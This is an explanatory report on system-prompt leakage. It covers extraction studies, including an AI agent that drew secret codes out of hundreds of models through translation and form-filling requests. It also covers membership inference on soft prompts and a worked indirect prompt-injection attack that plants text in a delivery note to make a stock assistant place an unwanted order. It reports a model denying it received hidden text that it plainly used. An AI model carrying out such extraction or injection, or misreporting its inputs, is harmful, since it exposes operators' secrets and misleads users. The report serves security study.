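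Xue tested 10,000 custom GPTs. More than 98.8% leaked their prompts in response to at least one of several queries, and about half of the rest did so in longer conversations.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent their query to eight of OpenAI's own models in ChatGPT, and none leaked. They conclude that customisation can weaken a model's built-in protection. That may be right, but eight results are weak evidence for it. Most of the eight models were also newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which the custom GPTs reported using when asked. The custom GPTs date from November 2023 to January 2024, so their leakage rate is a poor guide to applications built on current models.

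### A planted code in 363 models

The best source of evidence on recent models is *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), which describes a project called Nevan. The researchers took the text models listed on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and removed duplicates, leaving 363 models as of 6 October 2026.

Every model got the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal the code in any form, including translations and riddles. An AI agent then tried to extract the code, with a researcher steering it part of the time. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the 363 targets and leaked the code. Before showing the agent a reply, the software replaced the code with a placeholder, so the agent learned whether it had succeeded but never saw the code.

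The agent succeeded with 296 models, or 81.5% of the list. Another 17 could not be reached by ordinary text chat, and excluding them raises the rate to 85.5%.

Most of the successful requests, 233 of 296, looked like routine editing work. The agent asked the model to translate its instructions, reword them or adapt them for another country, while keeping any codes unchanged. These requests worked even though the system prompt had expressly ruled out translation. Other successful requests had the model fill in a form about the conversation, as if it were a document to label, or write notes in a part of the reply that the user supposedly couldn't see.

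The counts don't show which technique works best, because the agent stopped testing a model once it leaked. Each technique was therefore tried only on models that had resisted all the earlier ones. Translation into French came first and succeeded 116 times, but another language might have done just as well in its place.

Fifty models did not leak the marked secret. About half are OpenAI's, including versions of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. The others include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and recent versions of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Slightly older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, often leaked it. Newer models therefore seem to protect a marked secret better, but there are exceptions. GPT-5 did not leak it, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did.

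The 50 are more impressive given the agent's persistence. The agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 successes before it stalled. The researcher then steered it through roughly 2,700 more conversations with the difficult models, which yielded one more success.

Serpa and colleagues caution that a failure shows only that their particular attempts didn't work. They counted a success when one conversation drew out the code, and didn't measure how often the same request would work again. Because they required the exact code, they didn't count a partial leak from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which appears among the 50. The code also had no meaning, so the experiment can't show whether a model would guard a credit card number more carefully.

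### Why the rates are not comparable

All these rates lie between about 80% and 99%, which makes them look like repeated measurements of the same thing. They aren't.

| Source | Targets | What counted as a leak | Effort per target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications | Prompt content, confirmed by the developer or by the consistency rule | Published queries, ten times each | 89% |
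| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 4,648 custom GPTs | Instructions in the reply | One query | 92.9% |
| Xue | 10,000 custom GPTs | Instructions drawn out by at least one query | Several queries | Over 98.8% |
| Serpa and colleagues | 363 models | The exact planted code | From one conversation to dozens | 81.5% |

The 81.5% of models that leaked in Nevan can't be converted into a share of services, because Nevan counts every model once, regardless of how many services use it. A little-used model for role-playing games counts as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If most companies built on the 50 models that didn't leak, far fewer than 81.5% of services might leak. If they preferred cheaper or older models, the share could be higher. A real service may also have a filter that withholds suspicious replies, which the models in Nevan did not have.

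What the attacker has to obtain matters just as much. Suppose the stock assistant's prompt also contained a 16-character code for the ordering system. In Nevan, success would depend only on whether the reply included the code, not on whether it revealed the $5,000 approval limit. By Yang and colleagues' standard, a reply that gave the tools, the reorder rule and the approval limit would be a serious leak even without the code.

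Partial leaks can be far more common than complete ones. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measures how AI agents leak data, rather than prompts. In one of its settings, every trial leaked at least some of the protected data, but only 5.6% leaked all of it.

The studies also put very different amounts of effort into their attacks, which affects the rates. Ogundoyin and colleagues counted a custom GPT as safe if it refused one query, while a model in Nevan might face dozens of conversations with an agent that changed its approach as it went. Nevan's rate was still lower, but its targets had a stricter order to protect a single code and many were much newer, so the lower rate doesn't mean that its attacks were weaker.

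These rates don't show how likely a particular well-known product is to leak its prompt, and in some cases an attacker won't need to extract anything. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that contain system prompts from the programming tools Cursor, Devin and Replit and from more than 30 other AI products. An attacker would still have to check that the copy is genuine and up to date.

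## What does a leaked text prompt reveal about how the model was trained?

A leaked text prompt doesn't give an attacker the model's weights, but it can reveal habits that remain after training, because companies often write prompt rules to correct them.

The prompts of ordinary applications reveal little about how the model was trained, since they mostly describe the application's job. The long prompts that AI companies write for their own products reveal more. Some of these companies have also explained their rules publicly, so outsiders can check their interpretations against those explanations.

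### Stated facts, inferred faults and guesses

A reader can copy some information directly from a leaked prompt, typically the model's name, the date its training data ends, its tools, its reasoning effort settings, and the other models to which the service passes certain requests. For instance, the Fable 5 prompt that Anthropic publishes gives the model's name and adds that it shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. Companies often document such facts anyway. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, describes all five of that model's effort levels.

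A reader can infer a training fault from an instruction in the leaked prompt. Suppose the stock assistant's prompt forbade it to give stock counts in rhyme. Nobody would write that unless the assistant had been rhyming, and if nothing else in the prompt encourages verse, the habit probably came from training.

An interpretation of a prompt is a guess if other interpretations fit just as well. The company might have set the $5,000 approval limit because the assistant once placed a disastrous order, or only because it already had the same limit for its human staff.

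How far to trust an inferred fault depends on what else could explain the rule. Let F be the claim that training left the model with the fault, and R the presence of the rule. Then

odds(F | R) = odds(F) × Pr(R | F) / Pr(R | not F)

A rule in a leaked prompt is strong evidence about how the model was trained when a company would be very unlikely to write it for reasons unrelated to that training, so odd rules are the most informative.

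### The goblin rule in Codex

The prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are plainly relevant to the user's question. No law requires this odd rule, and it is hard to think of a business reason for it. OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, so this was not a leak. It is still a good test of what a prompt reveals about training, because OpenAI has explained where the model's habit of mentioning these creatures came from.

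OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's goblin mentions to "Nerdy", a personality setting that users could choose. OpenAI trained models for this setting by reinforcement learning, with a reward signal that favoured playful answers. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as ChatGPT's other answers.

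The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because it reused model-written answers, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples in later training. It has since removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added the rule to the Codex prompt.

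An outsider could have identified the fault from the rule, but not its cause. Even the list of creatures reflects OpenAI's findings. Its investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit but found most mentions of frogs legitimate, and the rule doesn't name frogs. Nothing in the rule points to the Nerdy reward, though, and GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI's own evidence for the cause is also somewhat indirect, because it compared how often the words appeared and didn't report retraining a model without the reward.

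### Repairs in Claude's prompts

Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5. The newer prompt adds an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig calls this a hot fix, a quick repair in place of retraining, and suggests that the habit of using these words was hard to train out or that somebody reported it too late.

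Another new line tells Claude not to say that self-harm works or helps, even to a person who says it does. Breunig suspects that safety training conflicts here with a trained tendency to please users.

In its safety report on the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with the problem by updating the Claude.ai system prompt, and was working on a training fix for future models. So Anthropic does repair training faults through the prompt, but the report doesn't establish whether the new line in the Fable 5.1 prompt has the same origin.

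This repair would interest an attacker more than a ban on goblins. It is in the prompt for Anthropic's own app, but a company that builds a service on the same model through the API writes its own prompt, which may well lack the repair. Anyone who has read Anthropic's prompt knows what to try against that service.

But Anthropic publishes some of its models' faults itself. Its guide warns developers that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium effort, and supplies text to add to the system prompt. Somebody who found that text in a leaked prompt would learn nothing about the model that isn't in the guide.

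### Rules with other causes

Many rules in a prompt were not written to correct a fault in training. For example, Willison quotes a notice in the Claude Opus 5 prompt about export controls and a related suspension. If asked, Claude is supposed to confirm the events and describe them fairly. It needs the notice because the events happened after its training data ended, so readers learn only that the data ended before then.

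Copyright explains other rules. Claude has been instructed never to reproduce song lyrics, not even a single verse, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news article that draws on the Washington Post. Claude may have memorised lyrics in training, but the rule doesn't prove it, because Anthropic would want the same rule for lyrics that Claude finds through web search.

Product policy explains more of the changes. Fable 5.1's prompt has a longer list of the financial details that Claude shouldn't store about a user. Salary and savings balances count as sensitive, for example, but rent and mortgage payments don't. Breunig takes the extra detail as a hint about what people use Claude for, which is a reasonable guess about customers but isn't evidence about training. Anthropic also deleted a passage that told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it. Breunig suggests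 that the passage may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product, but nothing in the text supports one explanation over the other.

Sometimes the prompt itself may cause the bad behaviour. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced an antisemitic tirade in July 2025. xAI responded by removing an instruction that told Grok to speak plainly and not to fear offending politically correct people, according to in.gr, presumably because it thought the line had contributed. In the goblin case, by contrast, OpenAI added a line to restrain a habit that came from training. Training may still have played a part in Grok's tirade, since another model might have taken the same instruction only as permission to be blunt.

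xAI also added a rule after complaints that Grok often based its answers on Musk's posts. If a user asks for Grok's own opinion on a contested political topic that needs no search, Grok must not search, and it must not rely on the views of Musk, xAI or earlier Grok answers. The rule is good evidence that Grok had the habit, because few companies would otherwise think of telling a chatbot to disregard its owner. Where the habit came from is a guess. Training may have taught the model to defer to Musk, or the model may have looked up Musk's opinions because it knew who had built it. The article gives no explanation from xAI that would settle the matter.

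Running the same model with and without a rule would help separate these causes. Anyone can try this with Codex, because OpenAI published a command that starts it without the goblin rule. Usually only the company can run this comparison on a hosted chatbot.

### The published and leaked prompts for Fable 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and published a system prompt for it. The same day, Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, posted a far longer text on GitHub. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), compares the two.

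| Text | Approximate length in characters |
|---|---|
| Published prompt | 31,900 |
| Leaked text | 953,700 |
| – rules on behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 |
| – definitions of 128 tools | 330,000 |
| – 44 skills, which are manuals for particular jobs | 428,000 |

Tools and skills make up about 82% of the difference, if the published prompt corresponds to part of the rules. The definition of one tool, which displays web applications, is 37,794 characters long, more than the whole published prompt. The skills cover jobs such as booking a table by phone, where Claude has to introduce itself as an AI assistant as soon as a person answers. A competitor could learn a great deal about the product from these definitions and skills, but very little about training.

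The remaining roughly 164,000 characters are additional rules, the most likely place to find repairs to trained behaviour. One rule forbids Claude to start subagents (copies of itself that work on parts of a task) unless the user asks for them. According to 凤凰网, this rule is meant to limit costs, because every new subagent has to process the context from scratch. The rule probably also restrains a trained habit, since Anthropic's guide lists starting more subagents than a task needs among the behaviours developers may see in Fable 5.2.

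Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude.ai and the mobile apps, but not for its programming tool Claude Code or for Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026). Pliny reportedly got the long text from Claude Code, so it and the published text at least partly cover different products. 凤凰网 therefore oversimplifies when it treats the whole difference between them as material that Anthropic kept hidden.

Claude also probably doesn't read the entire file in every conversation. At roughly four characters per token, the file is about 240,000 tokens long. Reading it once would cost a customer nearly $2 at the price of $8 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Caching would make later readings cheaper, but the software more likely loads many of the skills only when a task needs them.

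In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi also mentions a 950,000-character system prompt, but this is Pliny's file again, so the mention doesn't independently confirm that the leaked text is genuine.

Even a genuine copy goes out of date quickly. Fable 5's prompt told Claude to make one tool call for a single fact, 3 to 5 for a medium task and 5 to 10 for deeper research. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic replaced all the numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as the answer needs and no more. Breunig suggests that either Claude had been following the numbers too literally or Anthropic had since trained it for this task.

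In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic says that examples tend to constrain the Fable 5 class of models, which fits the first explanation. Most of a copy of Claude Code's prompt made before that cut would now be obsolete. Outsiders can check whether a copy of Claude.ai's prompt is out of date, because Anthropic also publishes the earlier versions of its prompts.

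### Did Anthropic weaken a skill on purpose?

According to 凤凰网, the leaked prompt states that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5.2's skill in optimising accelerator kernels during training. These kernels are the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. The prompt also tells Claude to be less confident in such tasks and to consult outside documentation.

If the article describes the passage correctly, the passage states this directly, so nobody has to infer it from an odd rule. The claim could still be false, because companies write prompts to change how a model behaves. Telling a model that its skill is weak may make it check the documentation more often, even if the claim is wrong.

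Some other evidence fits the claim without confirming it. In June, Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 disclosed limits on requests to help develop frontier language models, including the design of AI accelerators, and said users would not be able to see these limits (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic described them as safeguards on particular requests, which is different from weakening a skill for every user during the main training. The methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors to alter the model's internal calculations, and further training a small number of weights.

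In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the evaluator METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The motives suggested for this difference are guesses. The blogger finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose, to keep its effect on Anthropic's own research below a safety threshold. 凤凰网 says Anthropic wanted to stop other developers from using Claude to speed up the training of their models, and dismisses the official reason, safety, as a pretext.

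Researchers could test the claim about the skill itself by giving Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same kernel tasks through the API, without the leaked passage. If 5.2 did worse on these tasks but better on other programming, the weakness would have to come from the model or some hidden limit on the service, not from the passage.

A leaked prompt might not reveal such a limit. Steering vectors and extra training aren't text, and a modified prompt would appear only in a conversation that triggered the change. Services can also add text outside the system prompt. Pliny found that Claude's web version attaches a hidden effort label to each turn, and put a sentence about liking turtles inside the label. Claude twice replied that the message was blank, but when Pliny then asked it to guess a favourite animal, it answered "turtle", so a model's denial is evidently poor evidence about what text it has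 received.

### Text recalled from the weights

A request for the system prompt can also reveal text that was never in the prompt. Gizmodo reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, and the reply referred to a "soul overview", a long document about Claude's character and values. Weiss was used to Claude models inventing parts of their system message. But in an account Willison quotes, Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis.

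This text would pass as a real prompt under the consistency rule that Yang and colleagues used for applications, but Weiss concluded that the model had memorised it instead. The text was "too lossy to be runtime injection", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025), meaning that a model with the document in its context would have copied it more accurately. It was also too stable for the model to be making it up.

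Training on a text makes the model assign a higher probability to each next token in it. After enough repetition, the model may be able to recite the text when given its opening words. Unlike text in a prompt, the memorized text isn't stored in one place, so the model can lose or alter passages.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to imitate examples (Willison, 2025). The extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate.

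Anthropic published the full text as Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times as many as the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. In December, Askell had said the document was still changing, so the published version may differ from the one Opus 4.5 learned.

The constitution is much better evidence of how Anthropic trained the model than a prompt is, because it was itself used as training material. A prompt contains instructions for a finished model, so the reader has to infer from them how the model was trained.

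A memorised text is also harder to withdraw than a system prompt, which Anthropic can change without changing the model. The memorised text is stored in the weights, so it is present in every service that uses the model. An outsider can use this to find out where a leaked text came from, by calling the model through an API with no system prompt. If the same text still comes out, the model has probably memorised it, unless the provider adds hidden text to API requests too.

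## What does a leaked tuned prompt reveal about its training data and base model?

An attacker who steals a soft prompt, which is a table of numbers, can often work out which model it belongs to and roughly what task it was tuned for. In some experiments, researchers could also tell whether a particular record was in the training data.

Soft prompts leak as files, which someone may intercept on the way from the company that tuned them to the customer, or copy from a server. Asking the chatbot for its soft prompt won't produce the table of numbers, because the model outputs text.

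### What the file shows on sight

Suppose the wholesaler replaces the stock assistant's written prompt with a soft prompt tuned on past questions from staff. The soft prompt file has 20 rows and 4,096 columns. The number of columns must match the base model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses for each token. RoBERTa-base has a width of 768 and GPT2-XL a width of 1,600, so the file can't belong to either. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and several other models have a width of 4,096. Often the attacker doesn't need to guess among them, because PEFT, a popular library for this kind of tuning, normally saves a configuration file that names the base model.

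Without that file, the attacker can try the prompt on each candidate model, since soft prompts work poorly on models other than the one they were tuned on. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, tuned a prompt on a shrunken copy of Llama-2-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the prompt, the copy classified 78.8% of the reviews correctly, but the full Llama-2-7B classified only 55.3% correctly, down from 78.7% with no tuned prompt. A candidate that answers stock questions sensibly with the stolen prompt in front is probably the right model.

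The number of rows reveals much less, because whoever tunes the prompt chooses it. Wang, Xu and colleagues used 100 rows and found that 50 to 100 worked best, while other researchers use 16 or 20. The rows don't correspond one-to-one to rules or training examples.

### Turning the numbers back into words

Reading a soft prompt by replacing each row with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary table is usually misleading, because tuning doesn't keep the rows close to real words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites earlier work in which such readings gave no information about the task or even contradicted it.

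*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, a method that uses a model to describe its own soft prompt. It takes the model's internal response to the soft prompt and inserts it into a new request for a description of the task. This worked on some well-known classification tasks, but the results depend heavily on which of the model's layers the researchers choose.

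Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to write a dataset's labels when given the prompt tuned on it. They generated 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, and tuned a 20-row prompt for the original model on each one. On held-out prompts, the trained copy named 80% of the correct labels on average, while InSPEcT named none. For one prompt that sorted texts by musical instrument, it listed all five correct instruments but wrongly added a harp, a cello and a banjo.

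A second translator, trained on 539 more varied tasks, wrote whole instructions. When used as prompts, these instructions scored 0.22 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 0.7 for the original soft prompts. The true task descriptions didn't score much better, so much of the loss comes from replacing the soft prompt with words. Some translations were nearly perfect, but others were badly wrong. For example, the translator described a prompt for grading film reviews from terrible to great as one for sorting tweets into invitations, retweets and other information. An attacker who doesn't already know the task can't easily tell a good translation from a bad one.

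For the stock assistant, a translator might reveal that the prompt is used to choose between checking stock, reading paperwork and placing orders. It would be much less likely to produce the $5,000 approval limit, because its training examples describe each task but not how the prompt solves it. Each base model probably also needs its own translator, and building one took about three days on a single high-end graphics processor.

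### Why training leaves traces

Each round of tuning slightly changes the prompt's numbers. The finished prompt is therefore its starting values plus the sum of these changes, and every training example contributed to that sum.

The contribution of any one example is hard to find when a prompt is tuned on tens of thousands of them. If training makes 200 passes through only 40 examples, each example changes the prompt's vectors 200 times, and the prompt may then work better on those 40 questions than on new ones of the same kind. Many membership inference attacks depend on this effect, called overfitting.

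If a hospital tunes a prompt on scans of patients with a disease, an outsider who learns that someone's scan was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease. It would hardly matter if an outsider learned that a particular question about gloves was among the stock assistant's training examples.

### Testing for one record

*Your Prompts Are Not Safe* (Bian, Zhang et al., 2026) presents PIPRA, a membership inference attack that does not need the service's outputs. It targets prompts for vision-language models, which turn images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog is close to the words that describe it.

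The attacker must already hold the stolen prompt, the picture in question and its correct label. They also need a collection of similar pictures and a public vision-language model, ideally the one behind the service. With these they build practice cases whose answers they know:

1. The attacker divides their own pictures into groups. Half of each group will be members, meaning training examples, and the other half non-members.
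2. They tune a "shadow prompt" on the members of each group.
3. For each picture, the public model converts the shadow prompt and the picture's label into one vector, Eₚ, and the picture into another, Eₓ.
4. A small network learns to move Eₚ closer to the vectors of members and further from those of non-members.
5. A classifier learns to turn each adjusted pair into a membership score.
6. The attacker puts the stolen prompt and the picture through the same steps, and concludes that the picture was a training example if the score exceeds a threshold.

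The network in step 4 minimises

L = −log [ exp(sim(Eₚ, Eᵢₙ)/τ) / ( exp(sim(Eₚ, Eᵢₙ)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(Eₚ, Eₒᵤₜ)/τ) ) ]

where Eᵢₙ is the vector of a member, the sum runs over non-members, sim is cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the prompt is much closer to the member than to any non-member. Leaving this network out lowered PIPRA's results by about 7 percentage points.

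Bian and colleagues tested PIPRA on nine image datasets, using 16-vector prompts tuned for 200 passes over four pictures per class. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect attack gives 100%.

PIPRA's average AUC was 87.58%. Four rival methods that use the model's outputs or gradients averaged 77.05%, and the best of them reached 79.7%. PIPRA's lead of about 8 points over the best rival is striking because that rival needs white-box access.

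An attack with a high AUC can still leave the attacker unsure whether any one person was in the training data. When Bian and colleagues set the threshold so that PIPRA wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members, it found 14% to 32% of the members, depending on the dataset, and about 21% on average. If 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients were in the training data, the attack at that setting would correctly flag about 21 people and wrongly flag 99.

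The attack also gets weaker when the attacker's materials don't match the target's. On one dataset of everyday objects, its accuracy was 87% to 100% with the right base model and 67% to 83% with a wrong one. In Bian and colleagues' experiments, using different pictures also lowered accuracy, in one case sharply, although the researchers call the effect minimal. Against a prompt tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, accuracy was 93.8% with pictures from ImageNet, 92.4% with another collection of everyday objects, and 64.7% with photographs of faces.

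### Facts about the whole dataset

An attacker may care more about the training data as a whole than about one record. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on both. Each prompt was a border 30 pixels wide, made of 69,840 numbers, that the software adds to every picture.

Their membership attacks reached up to 93.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Attack success correlated strongly (0.89) with overfitting, which they measured as the gap between a prompt's accuracy on its training pictures and on new ones. Training on more data made the attacks less accurate. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 5,000 pictures cut one attack's accuracy from 86.6% to 64.0%.

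To infer properties of the whole dataset, Wu and colleagues tuned 2,000 shadow prompts on datasets whose make-up they knew, then trained an image classifier to recognise that make-up from the prompt alone. The classifier could always tell whether a prompt had been tuned on 500 or 2,000 pictures. It was 72% to almost 100% accurate at telling whether men made up 30% or 70% of the people in the pictures, and did similarly well on the share of young people. As few as 400 shadow prompts were enough to train it.

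These were multiple-choice questions, which are easier than estimating an unknown proportion. The classifier answered correctly 90.3% of the time with five possible proportions of men, and 95.4% of the time with six possible dataset sizes. A company might well want to keep such facts private, for instance if its training data barely included some group.

Wu and colleagues tried to hide the traces by adding random noise to the finished prompts. Moderate noise made the membership attacks little better than guessing and left the CIFAR10 prompt fairly usable, even when the attacker added noise to the shadow prompts too. Similar noise barely hindered property inference by an attacker who adapted in the same way. Dataset size remained almost perfectly recognisable even when the noise made the prompts useless.

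The likely reason is that a single picture changes the prompt only slightly, and noise can hide the change. A property such as the share of men affects the contributions of hundreds of pictures, so its effect is larger and spread over many of the 69,840 numbers. A classifier trained on enough noisy examples can learn to detect it. Wu and colleagues measured the difference but didn't test this explanation.

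### Do soft prompts for language models leak as much?

Wang, Xu and colleagues ran a membership attack on soft prompts for RoBERTa-base, an older language model, and got a much weaker result than the attacks on image prompts discussed so far. For a prompt tuned on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the AUC was 56.1%, slightly better than guessing. With differential privacy at ε = 8, it fell to 52.6%.

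Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. If datasets D and D′ differ in a single record, a training method A must satisfy Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Training software usually meets this limit by capping each example's effect on every training step and adding noise.

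The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation for the weak result. SST-2 has 67,300 training examples, and the tuning went through them only 20 times, but a prompt tuned on just 4,700 news transcripts, with 40 passes, still had an AUC of only 55.2%.

The attack may also have been too weak. It used the model's outputs and only eight shadow models, whereas PIPRA examines the prompt's own vectors. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of attack can matter. They tested prefix tuning, a method related to soft prompts that adds tuned vectors inside the model's layers, on the language model Pythia 1B. Their weaker attack compares the tuned model's loss with the untuned model's, and their stronger attack also uses a shadow version tuned on other records from the same private dataset.

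| Tuned vectors | Private data | Attack | AUC without differential privacy | AUC at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, RoBERTa-base | SST-2 | Eight shadow models | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Prefix, Pythia 1B | Unlike the base model's training data | Weaker | 92% | 50% |
| Prefix, Pythia 1B | Unlike the base model's training data | Stronger | 100% | 63% |
| Prefix, Pythia 1B | Similar to the base model's training data | Weaker | 96% | 55% |
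| Prefix, Pythia 1B | Similar to the base model's training data | Stronger | 100% | 90% |

The weak result for RoBERTa therefore does not hold for language models in general. At ε = 8, someone who tried only the weaker attack on these prefixes would have thought them nearly safe. The guarantee still allows leakage at this setting, because e⁸ is almost 3,000 and one record may make some results that many times more probable.

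Prefix tuning also trains far more numbers, which can hold more traces of the training data. Marek and colleagues trained about 130 million, compared with 76,800 in the RoBERTa prompt. Size can't be the only cause either, since PIPRA succeeded against just 16 vectors. Nobody has yet tested the stronger attack on an ordinary soft prompt for a current language model. Until somebody does, the 56.1% is not good evidence that a company can safely tune a prompt on a small set of private records.

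Marek and colleagues' attacks need the probability that the tuned model gives to each token. Many services don't return these probabilities, but an attacker who has stolen the prompt and can download the base model can calculate them. Knowing the base model also helps because the attacks worked best when the shadow version started from the same weights as the target, and were much weaker with other architectures or training data. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, using the wrong base model cut the accuracy of a membership attack from 83.1% to 50.1%. So the width of the table, which seems harmless, can help an attacker choose the right base model.

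Stronger privacy settings reduce the leak but can make prompts less useful. At ε = 0.1, the stronger attack's average AUC on prefixes was around 60%, and Marek and colleagues recommend an even lower ε. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that even ε = 8 lowered the accuracy of prompts for Llama-2-7B from 94.8% to 90.6% on SST-2, and from 93.5% to 83.7% on the news transcripts. Wu and colleagues couldn't keep their picture prompts useful even at ε = 20, perhaps because they had so little training data. The privacy guarantee covers single records, so it doesn't extend to the share of men in a dataset or the dataset's size.

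### Examples inside a written prompt

Companies can also put private examples into a written prompt, such as four past customer messages with the right replies. In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) asked whether an outsider who hasn't seen such a prompt can tell which examples are in it. Their attack uses the probability that the model assigns to a text's correct label, which tends to be higher if the text is in the prompt.

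On SST-2, the attack's average AUC was 72%. Duan and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, at roughly equal accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 13.7% of the examples in the prompts and 0.2% of those used for fine-tuning. Across four datasets, the rate for prompts was at least five times the rate for fine-tuning.

Duan and colleagues' results only weakly support the broader claim that prompting leaks more than fine-tuning. They used only GPT-2 models and fine-tuned just the last layer and a classifier on top of it. Each prompt held four examples, while the fine-tuned SST-2 model had 5,536, so part of the difference may come from the number of examples. They left soft prompts for future work. The larger of two GPT-2 models also leaked less than the smaller one, and current models are much larger than either.

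The attack matters only while the written prompt is secret. Once it leaks, anyone can read the four customer messages in full. With a soft prompt tuned on the same messages, an attacker would still have to guess which messages to test and accept some wrong answers.

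## When does a leaked prompt turn a hosted model into a white-box target?

A leaked prompt makes a hosted service a nearly white-box target only if the attacker also has the base model's weights. They can then run a close copy of the service on their own computer and calculate how any change to the input would affect the reply. An attacker who has only the prompt knows the service's instructions but still has to learn the rest from its outputs.

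| | Prompt unknown | Exact prompt known |
|---|---|---|
| Weights known | The attacker can run the model, but only with guessed prompts | Near-complete replica of the service |
| Weights unknown | Black-box access | Black-box access, plus the service's rules and tools in writing |

A stolen soft prompt often lets the attacker replicate the hosted model immediately, because the file contains the prompt's exact numerical values and the base model may well be publicly available to download. A written prompt extracted from a chatbot, by contrast, may contain mistakes.

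A leaked prompt also helps an attacker somewhat when the model is closed. If the wholesaler rents the stock assistant's model through an API, an attacker can rent the same model, give it the leaked prompt and test thousands of messages without the wholesaler noticing. This copy behaves much like the real assistant, but the attacker still can't run calculations on the model's internals.

### What a replica lets the attacker calculate

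Suppose instead that the assistant runs on an open-weight model M, the company names the model on its website, and the prompt p leaks. A dishonest supplier wants the assistant to place an unnecessary order. They can add some text δ to a delivery note that an employee will ask the assistant to summarise. The supplier chooses a target t, the reply they want M to write, and looks for

δ* = argmax_δ log P(t | p, x, δ)

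Here x is the rest of the input, and P is the probability that M generates t given the whole input. As in PLEAK's loss, the logarithm is a sum over the target's tokens, so small improvements for each token add up. If t has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the model generates the whole target about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% per token.

Anyone with p and the weights can calculate this for any δ, given a value for x. They can also use gradients, as PLEAK does, to estimate how the result would change if they replaced a token of δ. The wholesaler sees only the finished delivery note, not these trials.

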